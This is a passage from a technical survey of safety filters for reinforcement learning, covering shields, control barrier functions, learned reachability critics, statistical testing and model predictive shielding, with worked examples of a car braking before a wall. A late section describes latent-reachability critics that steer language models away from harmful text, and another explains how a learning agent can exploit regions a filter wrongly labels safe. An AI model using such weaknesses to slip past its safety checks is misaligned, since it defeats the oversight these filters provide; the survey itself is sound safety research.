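Shield synthesis, which Alshiekh and colleagues adapted to learning agents, needs only a coarse model. The designer divides the states into a limited number of groups, called an *abstraction*, and lists which groups could follow each group under each action. The synthesis algorithm starts with all groups that contain no failure states. It then repeatedly deletes any group from which no action is certain to lead to a remaining group, until no such group is left. The shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to a remaining group.

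This is the grid calculation with yes-or-no answers instead of margins. It is sound if the list includes every transition that can happen, but it blocks more than necessary. Suppose one group contains all states with a gap of 15 to 20 m and a speed of 8 to 12 m/s. A car at 15 m and 12 m/s needs 18 m to stop, so the program has to delete the whole group. The shield therefore also keeps the car out of states such as 19 m and 9 m/s, where it needs only about 10 m to stop.

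In return, shields can enforce rules about the order of events. Designers write these rules in *temporal logic*, a formal language for stating what must always hold, what must eventually happen and which sequences are allowed. For example, a rule might require a robot to stop at a line before entering a crossing. The abstraction must then record whether the robot has stopped, which can double the number of groups.

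Checking everything in advance is impractical for some machines, even if the designer uses few groups. Krasowski (2024) points out in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* that doing so for a self-driving car would require listing every traffic situation it could meet. The alternative is to check actions from the car's current state as it drives.

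### Enclosing the reachable states

To check an action from the current state, a program can calculate all the states that could follow and test whether any of them is a failure. The exact set of these states is usually too complicated to store, so the program uses a simpler shape that is certain to contain it. If the shape contains no failure states, neither does the exact set, so the action is safe. If the shape does contain a failure state, the program blocks the action, even though the action may be safe.

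A common shape is the *zonotope*, which is defined by a centre and a list of arrows. It contains every point reached from the centre by adding each arrow multiplied by some number between −1 and 1. Suppose the car's sensors place it 19 to 21 m from the wall, approaching it at 9 to 11 m/s. The centre is (20, 10), and the arrows are (1, 0) for the gap and (0, 1) for the speed. Coasting for a second subtracts the speed from the gap, so the centre moves to (10, 10) and the arrows become (1, 0) and (−1, 1). In the worst case, the car is now 8 m from the wall at 11 m/s.

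The program only has to transform the centre and the arrows. A zonotope with 50 arrows in 12 dimensions can be stored as 612 numbers, while a grid with 100 points per dimension would need 10²⁴ points. Wang and colleagues note that the computation such methods require grows polynomially with the number of dimensions instead of exponentially.

However, the shapes can grow too large. For example, if a square turns by 45 degrees and the program encloses it in an upright box, the box has twice the area of the square. If the program turns and encloses each new box in the same way, the tenth box has 1,024 times the area of the original square. Zonotopes can turn without this problem, but with nonlinear dynamics the program must still add some space at each step.

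The calculation also requires a plan for how the agent will act after the first step, so it checks that one plan instead of finding the largest safe set. If the plan is always to brake, the program blocks any action after which only steering would avoid the wall.

### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* h(s) is zero or more inside a region that the machine must not leave and negative outside it. The filter allows h to fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero:

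rate of change of h ≥ −α × h,

where α is a positive constant. (More general versions replace α × h with another increasing function of h.) At the boundary h is zero, so it must not fall any further. If some available action satisfies this condition everywhere in the region and the region contains no failures, the machine can stay in it forever.

For the car, h can be the gap minus v²/8. If the car brakes at u m/s², h changes at the rate −v(1 − u/4). With a gap of 20 m and a speed of 10 m/s, h is 7.5. With α = 1 per second, the condition requires 10(1 − u/4) ≤ 7.5, so the car must brake at 1 m/s² or more. If the agent proposes coasting, the filter brakes at 1 m/s², the closest allowed action, and then gradually harder as h falls. With α = 2, the filter would allow coasting here and intervene later.

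For many machines the condition is a linear inequality in the action, so a computer can find the closest allowed action many times a second. Finding a valid h is hard. Wang and colleagues say there is no universal formula for it, and that the known methods often produce regions smaller than the full safe set.

Some recipes for h also leave out the machine's limits. The car's gap alone doesn't work as h, because braking affects the speed immediately but the gap only later. A common solution is to limit the speed in proportion to the gap, for example to twice the gap. At 20 m, this would allow 40 m/s. To stay within the limit as the gap shrinks, the car would then have to brake at 80 m/s², 20 times its maximum. When Wang and colleagues applied this recipe to their race car, the supposedly safe region contained many doomed states because the recipe didn't account for the car's limits.

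Derajić adds that if no available action meets the condition, the filter cannot return one. Engineers therefore usually allow violations at a high penalty, but the guarantee doesn't hold while the condition is violated. The safety value is a good candidate for h because it covers the whole safe set and accounts for the machine's limits, but it has to be computed first.

### Working backwards from the safety rule

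*Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022) uses algebra instead of a grid and learns the model from data. A *weakest precondition* is the least restrictive condition on a program's input that guarantees a given property of its output. If a program adds 1 to x and the result must be positive, the weakest precondition is x > −1. In the paper's method, SPICE, the "program" is a model of the dynamics, its input is a state and a series of actions, and the required property is that the next few states are safe.

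Their example is a car with a speed limit of 1. Its speed changes by 0.1 times the acceleration in each step, plus an unknown error of at most 0.01. The car is moving at 0.9 and must obey the limit for two steps. Assuming the worst errors, the accelerations a₀ and a₁ must satisfy

0.91 + 0.1a₀ ≤ 1 and 0.92 + 0.1a₀ + 0.1a₁ ≤ 1.

The first condition requires a₀ ≤ 0.9, and the second requires a₀ + a₁ ≤ 0.8. If the agent proposes a₀ = 1, Anderson and colleagues give 0.8 as the closest safe action. This is correct if a₁ can't be negative. If the car can brake, it could accelerate at 0.9 now and brake slightly in the next step.

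SPICE learns a model that predicts one step ahead and approximates it by a linear formula near the current state. It then calculates the conditions an action must meet to be safe, executes the safe action closest to the one the policy proposed, and uses the new data to improve the model. In the first round of training there is no model yet, so the agent acts without protection.

The guarantee depends on how often the model's error exceeds the assumed limit. If this happens with probability δ at each step, the state i steps ahead, within the planning horizon, is safe with probability at least (1 − δ)^i. With δ = 1%, this lower bound is about 95% after five steps. The guarantee also requires the linear formula's error to stay within its own limit.

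Across ten simulated tasks, SPICE had on average 73% fewer safety violations during training than a version of Bharadhwaj and colleagues' conservative critics adapted to use the same kind of learned model, though this average depends heavily on two of the tasks.

| Task | Violations with SPICE | Violations with the critic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mountain car | 6 | 2,389 |
| Obstacle | 2 | 124 |
| Pendulum | 1,211 | 2,610 |
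| Adaptive cruise control | 286 | 137 |
| Car racing | 1,169 | 1,047 |
| Second obstacle task | 1,861 | 1,773 |

Without the mountain car and the first obstacle task, the same kind of average gives a reduction of only about 8%. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the critic did better on three tasks because the linear formula may be too inaccurate, and because SPICE looks only a few steps ahead, while a critic can learn about failures in the distant future.

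### When the model is wrong

*Verifiably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (VSRL), a method from *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020), avoids a grid by using a theorem prover. The prover shows that a rule such as "brake if you are too close" keeps a mathematical model of the machine safe in every state. The rule then becomes a filter for the learning agent. The paper lists what has to be true for the proof to apply to the real machine:

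- A vision system locates every relevant object to within a known error.
- The agent starts in a safe state, and after safe actions it always has another safe action available.
- The model of the environment includes everything that can really happen.
- The model of the agent's own behaviour does too.

Under these conditions, VSRL had no safety violations during training on four simple simulated tasks. The same learning algorithm without the filter had between 3,733 and 13,983 violations per task. The filtered agents earned about the same reward as the unfiltered ones on three tasks and much more on the fourth, cruise control.

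The other methods need similar or stronger assumptions. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* criticises earlier formal methods, including the shields of Alshiekh and colleagues, for assuming that the agent knows the exact positions of all relevant objects. Someone also has to define failure precisely. Krasowski notes that people understand safety intuitively but find it tedious to formalise. If the definition is too loose, a program may be able to verify only useless actions, such as standing still at an intersection.

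If the model is wrong, reachability analysis gives wrong labels even when the calculation is correct. Suppose an oracle's model assumes a dry road, but the road is wet and the brakes are half as strong. With the car 30 m from the wall at 10 m/s, the oracle approves coasting for a second, which leaves 20 m. Even if it corrects every later action to full braking, the car hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s.

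The guarantee also provides no way to detect this in advance. A safety critic can learn from the crash, and SPICE can update its model, but a fixed table of values stays the same until someone corrects the model and recalculates the table. An agent that earns more reward by braking late is especially at risk, because it stays close to the calculated boundary, where a small error in the model can cause a crash.

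Engineers can protect the car by always assuming the worst road, but the highest safe speed 20 m from the wall then falls from 12.6 to 8.9 m/s, even on dry days. They can instead add the road's grip as a third dimension of the grid, which requires 100 times as many cells if grip is divided into 100 levels. The car can then drive faster when the road is dry, but only if it can measure the grip before it needs to brake.

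## Learning the reachability result with a neural network, and testing it

A neural network can replace the grid by learning to output an approximate safety value for any state. Its size doesn't have to grow a hundredfold with every extra dimension, so it can handle machines far too complex for a grid. But its values contain errors, and an error near the boundary of the safe set can cause the oracle to allow an unsafe action or block a safe one.

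### Fitting the equation at random points

When time is continuous, the safety value over a period that ends at time T satisfies a differential equation:

min{ margin(s) − V(s, t), ∂V/∂t + max over a of (rate at which V changes under a) } = 0,

with V(s, T) = margin(s). Either the present margin is the lowest the agent will see, so it equals the value, or the value stays constant while the agent acts as safely as possible.

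DeepReach (Bansal and Tomlin, 2021) trains a network to satisfy this equation. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) describes how such methods work. The program repeatedly picks random states and times, calculates how far the left side of the equation is from zero there, and adjusts the network to reduce this error. The correct values are known at time T, and training spreads them backwards to earlier times.

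For example, suppose the network's guess for the car is V = gap − v²/16, which uses half the true stopping distance. Under full braking, this guess changes at a rate of −v + v/2, or −5 m/s when the car is moving at 10 m/s. The left side of the equation is therefore −5 instead of zero, so training changes the guess. With the correct formula, gap − v²/8, the rate is −v + v = 0.

Bansal and Tomlin demonstrated DeepReach on nine- and ten-dimensional problems. The method needs a model of the dynamics to calculate the rates. A small average error at the sampled points doesn't prove that the value is accurate everywhere, because the network may be wrong in a small region with few samples.

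Derajić has the network predict only a correction, which the program subtracts from the margin. The correction can't be negative, so the value can never exceed the margin. This rules out the worst kind of error, labeling a state inside a known obstacle as safe, however badly the network performs. The network can still label a doomed state as safe. For many machines, the safest action is always an extreme one, such as full braking or full acceleration. Derajić therefore trains the network without a grid, using values that a program estimates by searching through sequences of extreme actions. This method worked for systems with up to 13 state variables.

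### A discount that makes learning converge

Reinforcement learning can estimate the safety value without a model, from records of which state followed which action. But the undiscounted equation has more than one solution, and a network may learn a wrong one. A grid program avoids the wrong solutions by starting from the margins and only lowering them, whereas a network can start with any values, and its errors can raise or lower its estimates.

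Suppose the car is parked 20 m from the wall. Its true safety value is 20, but the network outputs −1 for this state and every state the car could move to. The equation takes the smaller of the margin and the best next value, min{20, −1} = −1, so the update leaves the wrong value unchanged.

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, solved this problem by adding a discount factor γ:

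V(s) = (1 − γ) × margin(s) + γ × min{ margin(s), max over a of V(s′) }.

We can read γ as the probability that the episode continues. If the episode ends now, only the present margin counts. With γ = 0.9, the next estimate for the parked car is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × (−1) = 1.1. The one after that is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1.1 = 2.99, and further updates bring it close to 20.

More generally, if two guesses for V differ by at most d in every state, they differ by at most γd after an update. Choosing the best action can't increase the difference, and neither can taking the minimum with the same margin. The update then multiplies the result by γ. Such an update is called a *contraction*. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (2018) explains that repeating a contraction leads to a single solution from any starting guess, and that the undiscounted safety update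 isn't a contraction. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) proves that a version that scores state-action pairs and assumes the worst possible disturbance is also a contraction. These proofs assume exact updates of every state, but a network's update is only approximate, so its training can still go wrong.

### How the discount moves the boundary

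The discounted equation's single solution differs slightly from the true value. Averaging with the current safety margin can only raise the value, so the discount makes states look safer than they are.

The car 16 m from the wall at 12 m/s has a true value of −2, because full braking takes the gap to 6 m, 0 m and finally −2 m. With γ = 0.9, its discounted value is

0.1 × 16 + 0.9 × [0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × (−2))] ≈ 0.68.

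This is positive, so the filter would label a doomed state as safe. A larger discount factor reduces the error but makes wrong starting values disappear more slowly.

| Discount factor | Smallest gap labelled safe at 12 m/s | Distance past the wall when braking fully from there | Updates until a starting error shrinks to 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 15.3 m | 2.7 m | 44 |
| 0.99 | 17.7 m | 0.28 m | 459 |
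| 0.9999 | 17.997 m | 3 mm | about 46,000 |
| 1 (no discount) | 18 m | 0 | may never happen |

Raising the threshold, as Sue and colleagues do for their critic, can make up for this error, but the right threshold differs between states. With γ = 0.9, the threshold would have to be about 2.7 for the filter to be safe at 12 m/s. At 4 m/s, where the discount shifts the boundary by only 0.2 m, the same threshold would make the car keep a gap of about 4.5 m when 2 m is enough.

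A common compromise is to raise γ during training. In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that this ties stability to accuracy, because a γ below 1 keeps training stable but only a γ close to 1 gives accurate values. They also note that each update carries information about a failure back only one step. Their method instead looks ahead over a random number of recorded steps and takes the worst safety reading. It includes the network's estimate for the last state only some of the time, which keeps the update a contraction. With their main setting, the look-ahead averages 100 steps before they cap its length.

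Chen and colleagues report more accurate boundaries and margins than with one-step updates, in tests that included a real humanoid robot. However, their network learns to predict whether one policy will fail, not whether some policy could avoid failure. If the target leaves out the estimate for the last state, it also excludes any later failure, so this method can err in the same direction as discounting does.

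Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues apply discounting to a different problem, in which the machine must reach a target without failing on the way. In this problem, the error is always on the safe side, because an episode that ends before the machine reaches its target doesn't count as a success. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) argues that earlier methods either converged or kept the correct meaning, but not both, and proposes an update that does both.

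### Learning yes or no without a discount

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, drop the discount and the margin. Their critic gives each action a 1 if it is unsafe and a 0 if it is safe:

b(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) × min over a′ of b(s′, a′),

where I(s) is 1 in the failure set and 0 elsewhere. An action is unsafe if the agent has already failed or if every action in the next state is unsafe.

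This equation also has many solutions, and one of them labels everything unsafe. Castellano and colleagues prove that in every other solution, even a wrong one, the agent can remain forever in the region labelled safe without failing, and can't enter that region from outside.

For the car, one wrong solution treats a line 10 m before the wall as if it were the wall. A car that can still stop before the line can remain in the safe region, and a car that can't will never get back into it, since it has no reverse gear. This rule never causes a crash, but it needlessly stops the car from parking within 10 m of the wall. Specifying that a car parked 2 m from the wall is safe rules this solution out.

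The algorithm therefore starts with some state-action pairs that people already know to be safe. The agent collects experience by choosing at random among the actions that the network labels safe. The algorithm then uses the equation to work out which of the recorded actions are unsafe, and trains the network on both sets of labels. Because training changes the network, the algorithm then recalculates the labels. It repeats this until the network's outputs match all the labels.

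Castellano and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum that must not fall below horizontal, with five possible torques. The method had far fewer failures during training than a discounted critic with γ = 0.9999. After training, choosing at random among the actions it labelled safe almost never led to failure. The discounted critic was equally safe only with the strictest thresholds, which left the agent fewer actions.

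The theorem applies only to deterministic dynamics and to solutions that satisfy the equation in every state. A network may satisfy the equation on all the recorded data but violate it elsewhere, and then the theorem gives no guarantee.

### From RESPO to a humanoid that falls away from people

Reachability values can also guide a policy's training. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai and colleagues, 2023) introduced RESPO, which estimates from which states the agent can still avoid all violations. It trains the policy to maximise reward while staying safe in those states, and to return to them from elsewhere with as few violations as possible. RESPO is now a standard comparison for newer methods. Its weakness is that a policy can be safe because it does almost nothing. In the drone tasks in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*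 (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026), RESPO's policy essentially hovered in place and earned very little reward.

If one policy has to learn both safety and the task, the two goals can pull it in opposite directions. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, separate them with four networks:

- A *safety critic* learns the discounted safety value of each state and action from recorded experience.
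- A *backup policy* learns the action with the best safety value in each state, because a program can't try every possible movement of a robot with 29 joints.
- A *filter* takes the agent's proposal and outputs the action to execute.
- A *task policy* learns from reward alone, with the filter as part of its environment.

Training the filter reduces

(size of the change to the action)² + λ × (shortfall of the safety value below the required level).

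The shortfall is zero for actions that are safe enough according to the critic. λ grows during training, so safety gradually takes priority. If no action is safe, a projection onto the safe actions has no solution, but this formula still leads to an action close to the least harmful one by the critic's estimate.

The main test used a simulated humanoid robot that had to keep every part of its body out of a region representing a person. Falling over didn't in itself count as unsafe.

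| Task and method | Attempts without entering the region | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Walking, no filter | 80.37% | 2,428 |
| Walking, safest hand-designed filter with the highest reward | 99.95% | 2,182 |
| Walking, FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 |
| After a push, no filter | 21.53% | 123 |
| After a push, safest hand-designed filter | 84.52% | 116 |
| After a push, FAITH | 85.45% | 80 |

The 99.95% corresponds to about two unsafe attempts out of 4,096. In the walking task, FAITH was as safe as the best control barrier function and earned more reward. After a push, its safety rate was higher by less than one percentage point, which could be chance, and its reward was clearly lower. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower reward to FAITH letting the robot lose its balance and fall away from the person. The same networks were also demonstrated on a real robot, with boxes in place of a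 person, but without measured failure rates.

On a one-dimensional task where the exact answer is known, FAITH was safe in every attempt that started from a state where safety was possible, and its reward was within 1% of the optimum. When the task policy didn't train with the filter, the safety rate fell to 97.5%. Without extra experience from the backup policy, it averaged 84% and varied widely between runs. With λ capped at a quarter of its usual maximum, almost every attempt was unsafe. Zhang and colleagues say the learned controller has no formal guarantee because of the discount, the finite λ and the networks' errors.

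### When the safe actions are far apart

A drone flying towards a tree can pass it on the left or the right, but averaging the two actions would steer it into the tree. Many learning algorithms use policies that choose an action near a single average, so they handle such cases badly. A *diffusion policy* can represent separate groups of actions. It starts from random noise and refines it step by step into an action, so different starting noise can send the drone to different sides of the tree.

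*Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) trains a diffusion policy with two critics, one for reward and one for the discounted safety value. If the safety critic labels any action in the current state safe, training moves the policy towards higher reward among those actions. If it labels none safe, training moves the policy towards actions whose worst violation is less severe.

Li and colleagues prove how much margin is enough to make up for errors in the safety critic. If the critic's values are never wrong by more than 0.5 m, a program that accepts only actions with a value of at least 0.5 m accepts no unsafe action, because the true values of those actions can't be below zero. The proof takes the error limit as given, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows in general how to establish one for a critic that learns while its data keep changing. They set the margin to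 zero in their own experiments.

The method still did well in tests. In a benchmark where a simulated two-legged runner must stay under a speed limit, the runner trained with this method exceeded the limit in an average of 0.0 steps per episode, compared with 8.4 for RESPO and at least 28 for the other three methods. It also earned more reward than the RESPO runner, which had ten times as much training experience. The method predicted more reliably than the others which starting states were safe for a drone that had to hold a position and for a simulated fighter aircraft, but RESPO predicted better for a drone following a circle close to its height limits. In the drone and aircraft tasks, Li and colleagues evaluated every method at its best point in training, which probably makes all the results there look better than a single fixed run would.

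### Filters that imagine the future from camera images

These methods still need a formula for the margin, and some kinds of harm have none. Nobody can easily write down the distance between a robot's current state and a spilled bag of sweets. Nakamura and colleagues' latent safety filters, from 2025, learn both the dynamics and the failure set from camera images:

1. A world model learns the dynamics. The *latent state* is its compressed version of a camera image.
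2. People label images that show a failure, such as a spill. A classifier learns to recognise failures from the latent state, and its score serves as the safety margin.
3. A safety critic learns the discounted value from sequences that the world model imagines, so the robot doesn't have to cause more spills.
4. During use, the critic checks each proposed action, and a learned fallback policy supplies the correction.

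With this filter, a real robot arm avoided spilling the contents of a bag, whether a person or a trained policy proposed the actions.

The critic's accuracy is limited by the two models it learns from. If the world model wrongly predicts that the bag will stay upright, the classifier will correctly label the imagined scene safe, and the filter will allow the spill. If the world model predicts 95% of spills and the classifier detects 95% of those, the critic receives a correct warning for only about 90% of spills, assuming the errors are independent. Neither model can make up for information the sensors miss, as in Kim and colleagues' bottle experiment.

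The network's errors are likely to be largest in situations unlike the training data, where it still gives an answer. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy address this in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025). Their filter estimates how uncertain the world model is about each prediction and uses held-out data to set a limit on this uncertainty. Exceeding the limit counts as a failure, just like a spill. The reachability calculation then treats a state as unsafe if the robot can't avoid reaching an unfamiliar situation from it, so the filter intervenes while the robot can still stay in familiar ones. In their experiments with a robot arm, this prevented failures that ordinary latent filters had confidently labelled safe. However, the filter also keeps the robot away from unfamiliar situations that are harmless.

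### The same calculation inside a language model

Two 2025 papers applied this idea to language models. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token changes its internal numbers. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal) treats these numbers as the state and harmful text as the failure set. A critic learns to predict harmful text several tokens before it appears, and a filter then changes the internal numbers slightly to steer the model away from it. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya and colleagues) uses a similar critic to replace risky outputs of AI agents with safer ones instead of simply refusing, in settings that include simulated driving and online shopping.

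The labels here come from judgements about text, on which people often disagree, whereas a car's failure set is defined physically. The critic learns to predict these judgements, including any mistakes in them.

### Testing 3,000 starting states

A learned safe set comes without a proof, but a tester can check it statistically. The simplest test is to draw random starting states from the set, run the learned safety policy from each, and count the failures.

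As with a classifier's miss rate, 3,000 runs without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, because at a rate of 0.1% the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The calculation uses only the results of the runs, so it works for any network, and the number of runs needed doesn't depend on how many dimensions the state has.

If some runs fail, the tester can shrink the safe set instead of retraining the network. This is the idea behind *scenario optimisation*, which Lin and Bansal applied to learned reachable sets in 2023. Suppose 12 of the 3,000 runs fail, and the highest safety value among their starting states is 0.4. The tester then counts a state as safe only if its value is above 0.4. With 95% confidence, at most about 0.1% of starts from the original set would pass this stricter rule and still lead to a failed run. If only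 half of the original starts pass the rule, at most about 0.2% of those would fail.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* gives a reliable limit on the error of any model's predictions. Suppose a model predicts where a drone will be in one second. The tester records how far off 1,000 predictions were and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. If a new case comes from the same source as the recorded ones, its error has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 901st.

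Ma and colleagues use this to check policies when the dynamics are unknown. A network learns to predict the next state, and conformal prediction gives an error limit for each future step. These limits define a region around each predicted state that probably contains the true state. A starting state passes the check if none of these regions touches the failure set. During training, a second network approximates the error limits, so the policy can learn to avoid situations where the predictions are too uncertain.

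The limits must hold for a whole run, not just for one step. One simple method is to divide the allowed error probability among the steps. If the total is 10% and a run has 50 steps, each step is allowed 0.2%. With 1,000 recorded runs, this method can cover at most 100 steps, because for longer runs the limits would have to be larger than every recorded error.

Ma and colleagues recorded 1,000 runs to set the limits and checked 2,000 new starts. Their theorem says that the probability of a safe run is at least

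(share of starts that pass − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) × (1 − α) × (1 − δ),

where N is the number of starts, α is the allowed error probability for the predictions, and δ allows for an unlucky sample of starts. In the experiments, N was 2,000, α was 0.1 and δ was 0.05. Even if every start passes, the result is (1 − 0.03) × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 83%. This lower bound is much weaker than the limit from counting failures in 3,000 real runs.

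The theorem also assumes that the prediction limits hold with 90% probability for each starting state. Ordinary conformal prediction guarantees this only on average over starting states, so the limits could be too small for the most dangerous states.

The method is still useful for comparing policies and for training them. In balancing a pole on a cart, Ma and colleagues certified their policy for at least 50 steps, while none of the five alternatives had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. Across seven tasks, their method was the only one that combined strong guarantees with good reward.

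### Why training can make a passed test irrelevant

These results, like a classifier's measured miss rate, hold only for cases drawn the same way as the test cases. They may not hold as an agent learns, because learning can change which states it visits.

Suppose one start in 2,000 lies in a region that the network wrongly labels safe. A test with 3,000 starts has a 22% chance of missing this region. If the region contains a shortcut, the agent may learn to enter the region in one episode out of five. The agent's failure rate is then 20%, although the filter has not changed and the filter's test result was below 0.1%.

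Even if an agent doesn't find such a region, it stays close to the boundary when braking late earns it more reward. The errors caused by the discount occur near the boundary, but most states sampled uniformly from a large safe set are far from it.

A tester can repeat the test with states the trained agent visits. The result then applies to that version of the agent, and may go out of date again with further training. Ma and colleagues' guarantee likewise applies to one fixed policy.

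Zhang and colleagues tested this risk by freezing a trained FAITH filter and training new task policies against it from scratch. In the one-dimensional task, where the highest reward lay outside the safe region, the new policy was safe in 99.98% of attempts. In a task where a simulated car drove in circles, it was safe in every attempt. The new policies therefore exploited almost no weaknesses in the filter, but both tasks are much simpler than controlling a humanoid, and the filter had already learned from another agent pursuing the same reward.

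## Checking an action by simulating what follows

A learned safety value has to be right in every state the agent might visit, while a program that can simulate the machine only has to judge the action the agent is proposing now. The program simulates that action, then searches for a continuation that ends in a state known to be safe. If it finds none, it rejects the action. The rollout-based filter in Oh and colleagues' Safety Gymnasium experiments worked this way.

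### Keeping a way out

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, assumes an exact model without randomness, a fallback policy, and a region in which the fallback policy stays safe forever. For the car, the fallback policy is to brake fully, and the region could be every state in which the car is parked short of the wall.

Suppose the car is 20 m from the wall at 10 m/s, and the agent proposes coasting for a second. The program does the following:

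1. It simulates coasting, which leads to 10 m and 10 m/s.
2. From there it simulates the fallback policy, and the car crashes.
3. It refuses to coast and brakes instead.

If the agent had proposed braking, the simulated car would have stopped 7.5 m from the wall, and the program would have allowed the action. The program makes a new decision at every step, so the agent gets control back as soon as one of its proposals passes.

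Bastani calls a state *recoverable* if the fallback policy takes the machine from that state into the known region within N steps without failing on the way. The program allows the agent's proposed action if it leads to a recoverable state. Otherwise, it takes the next step of the fallback policy, which also leads to a recoverable state because the rest of the route still reaches the known region without failing. An agent that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays in recoverable states. If the simulation takes too long, the program can refuse the action.

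Each check simulates at most N steps after the proposed action. Unlike a grid calculation, it examines only one path, and it can account for a new obstacle as soon as the obstacle is in the simulation.

The part of the fallback policy that steers towards the known region can be an ordinary neural network with no guarantee of its own, because the program checks where it leads each time. If the network steers poorly, the program blocks more actions unnecessarily, but the agent doesn't fail more often.

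Bastani tested this on a cart that had to travel right while keeping a pole within 0.15 radians (about 9°) of vertical. The agent had trained on runs of 200 steps, and at that length it was safe without a filter and travelled further than with one. On runs of 1,000 steps, the unfiltered agent was within the limit in almost none of the states it visited, while the filtered agent never exceeded it. A version of the filter that could keep the pole balanced but not steer back to balance from further away was just as safe, but hardly let the cart move.

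### Searching for a plan

A single fallback policy may fail where another course of action would have worked. A *predictive safety filter* searches for a plan instead. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, have the computer choose a sequence of actions u₀, u₁, …, u_{N−1} that minimises

‖u₀ − proposed action‖,

on condition that every planned state and action stays within its limits and the last state lies in a known safe region. The filter executes u₀. If the proposal is safe, u₀ equals the proposal, and otherwise it is the nearest action from which the search found a way to safety.

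The search can fail to find a plan even if it found one a step earlier. The filter then uses the previous plan, which still has N − 1 steps left and ends in the safe region. If the search keeps failing, the machine follows that plan to its end, where a simple controller known to work in that region takes over.

This reasoning needs an accurate model. To allow for errors, Wabersich and Zeilinger make the limits stricter for later steps of the plan. They multiply each limit i steps ahead by 1 − εᵢ, where

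εᵢ = ε × (1 − ρ^(i/2)) / (1 − ρ^(1/2)).

Here ε sets the size of the safety allowance, and ρ, between 0 and 1, is larger for machines that are slower to correct a deviation. In the test, a pendulum had to swing from hanging down (0°) to upright (180°) without passing 185°. With ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.99, the 185° limit tightens to about 181° one step ahead and 118° nineteen steps ahead. Every plan had to end with the pendulum hanging almost still. The pendulum reached the top after eight attempts, or 30 seconds, without breaking a limit, and the filter intervened less as the model improved. Without the filter, the same learner broke the limits.

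Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) point out in *Predictive control barrier functions* that small errors beyond the allowance can still leave the filter without a valid plan. They add a second search, which always has a solution because it penalizes breaking the limits instead of forbidding it. This search gradually brings the machine back to states where the original filter works.

Several papers extend Bastani's method. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Li and Bastani, 2019) handles random dynamics, and *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) looks for the way back to safety that earns the most reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) learns the dynamics from data and requires only that recovery be very likely. This last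 paper reports that running its check at every step takes most of the training time.

All these methods need someone to specify a safe region. That is easy for a parked car but harder for a robot driving fast over rough ground, because the combinations of speed and slope that will flip it may be unknown.

### Reversibility in place of a safe region

Pflueger and Everett replace the safe region with a requirement that the agent be able to return to where it was. They assume that failure is permanent, so no sequence of actions leads out of the failure set.

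Suppose the agent is in a state s in the safe set, and its proposed action leads to s′. If some sequence of actions leads from s′ back to s, then s′ is in the safe set too. The agent can't have failed at s′ or on the way back, because it could never reach s after a failure, and once it is back at s, it can stay safe forever.

The program can then treat s′ as a known safe state and apply the same test to the next action, so it needs only one known safe state to start from and no labels for the states in between. The test also rules out doomed states, since they have no route back to safety.

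Pflueger and Everett's algorithm, SAVMPC (Safety Assessment Via Model-Predictive Control), turns this into a filter:

1. *Project.* The program draws an action from the agent's policy and simulates it to find s′.
2. *Plan back.* It searches for a sequence of at most T actions that takes the simulated machine from s′ to within a distance δ of s.
3. *Accept.* If it finds one, the agent executes the action, and the program keeps the plan as a way back.
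4. *Resample or abort.* If it finds none, it draws another action from the policy and tries again. After a set number of refusals, it ends the attempt and resets the environment.

The search uses MPPI (model predictive path integral control), an existing planner that simulates many random variations of a plan and shifts the plan towards the ones that come closest to the target. It needs only the simulator's output, not its equations. The tolerance δ is needed because a random search would almost never hit s exactly.

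The search can fail even when a way back exists, so the check rejects some safe actions. With an accurate simulator and no tolerance, it would never approve an action the agent can't return from, because the plan would prove that the agent can return.

### Comparing SAVMPC with a true oracle

Pflueger and Everett simulated a wheeled robot among 15 round obstacles inside a boundary. They drove it with a random policy for 300,000 trajectories of ten steps each, and at each step they compared SAVMPC's output with that of an oracle that had the true constraints.

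The two gave different answers 264,064 times with a tight tolerance (δ = 0.075) and 27,974 times with a loose one (δ = 0.15). If every trajectory ran its full length, these are about 8.8% and 0.9% of 3 million checks. All the differences were needless blocks, which occurred at an average distance of 0.302 from the obstacles and boundary with the tight tolerance and 0.081 with the loose one.

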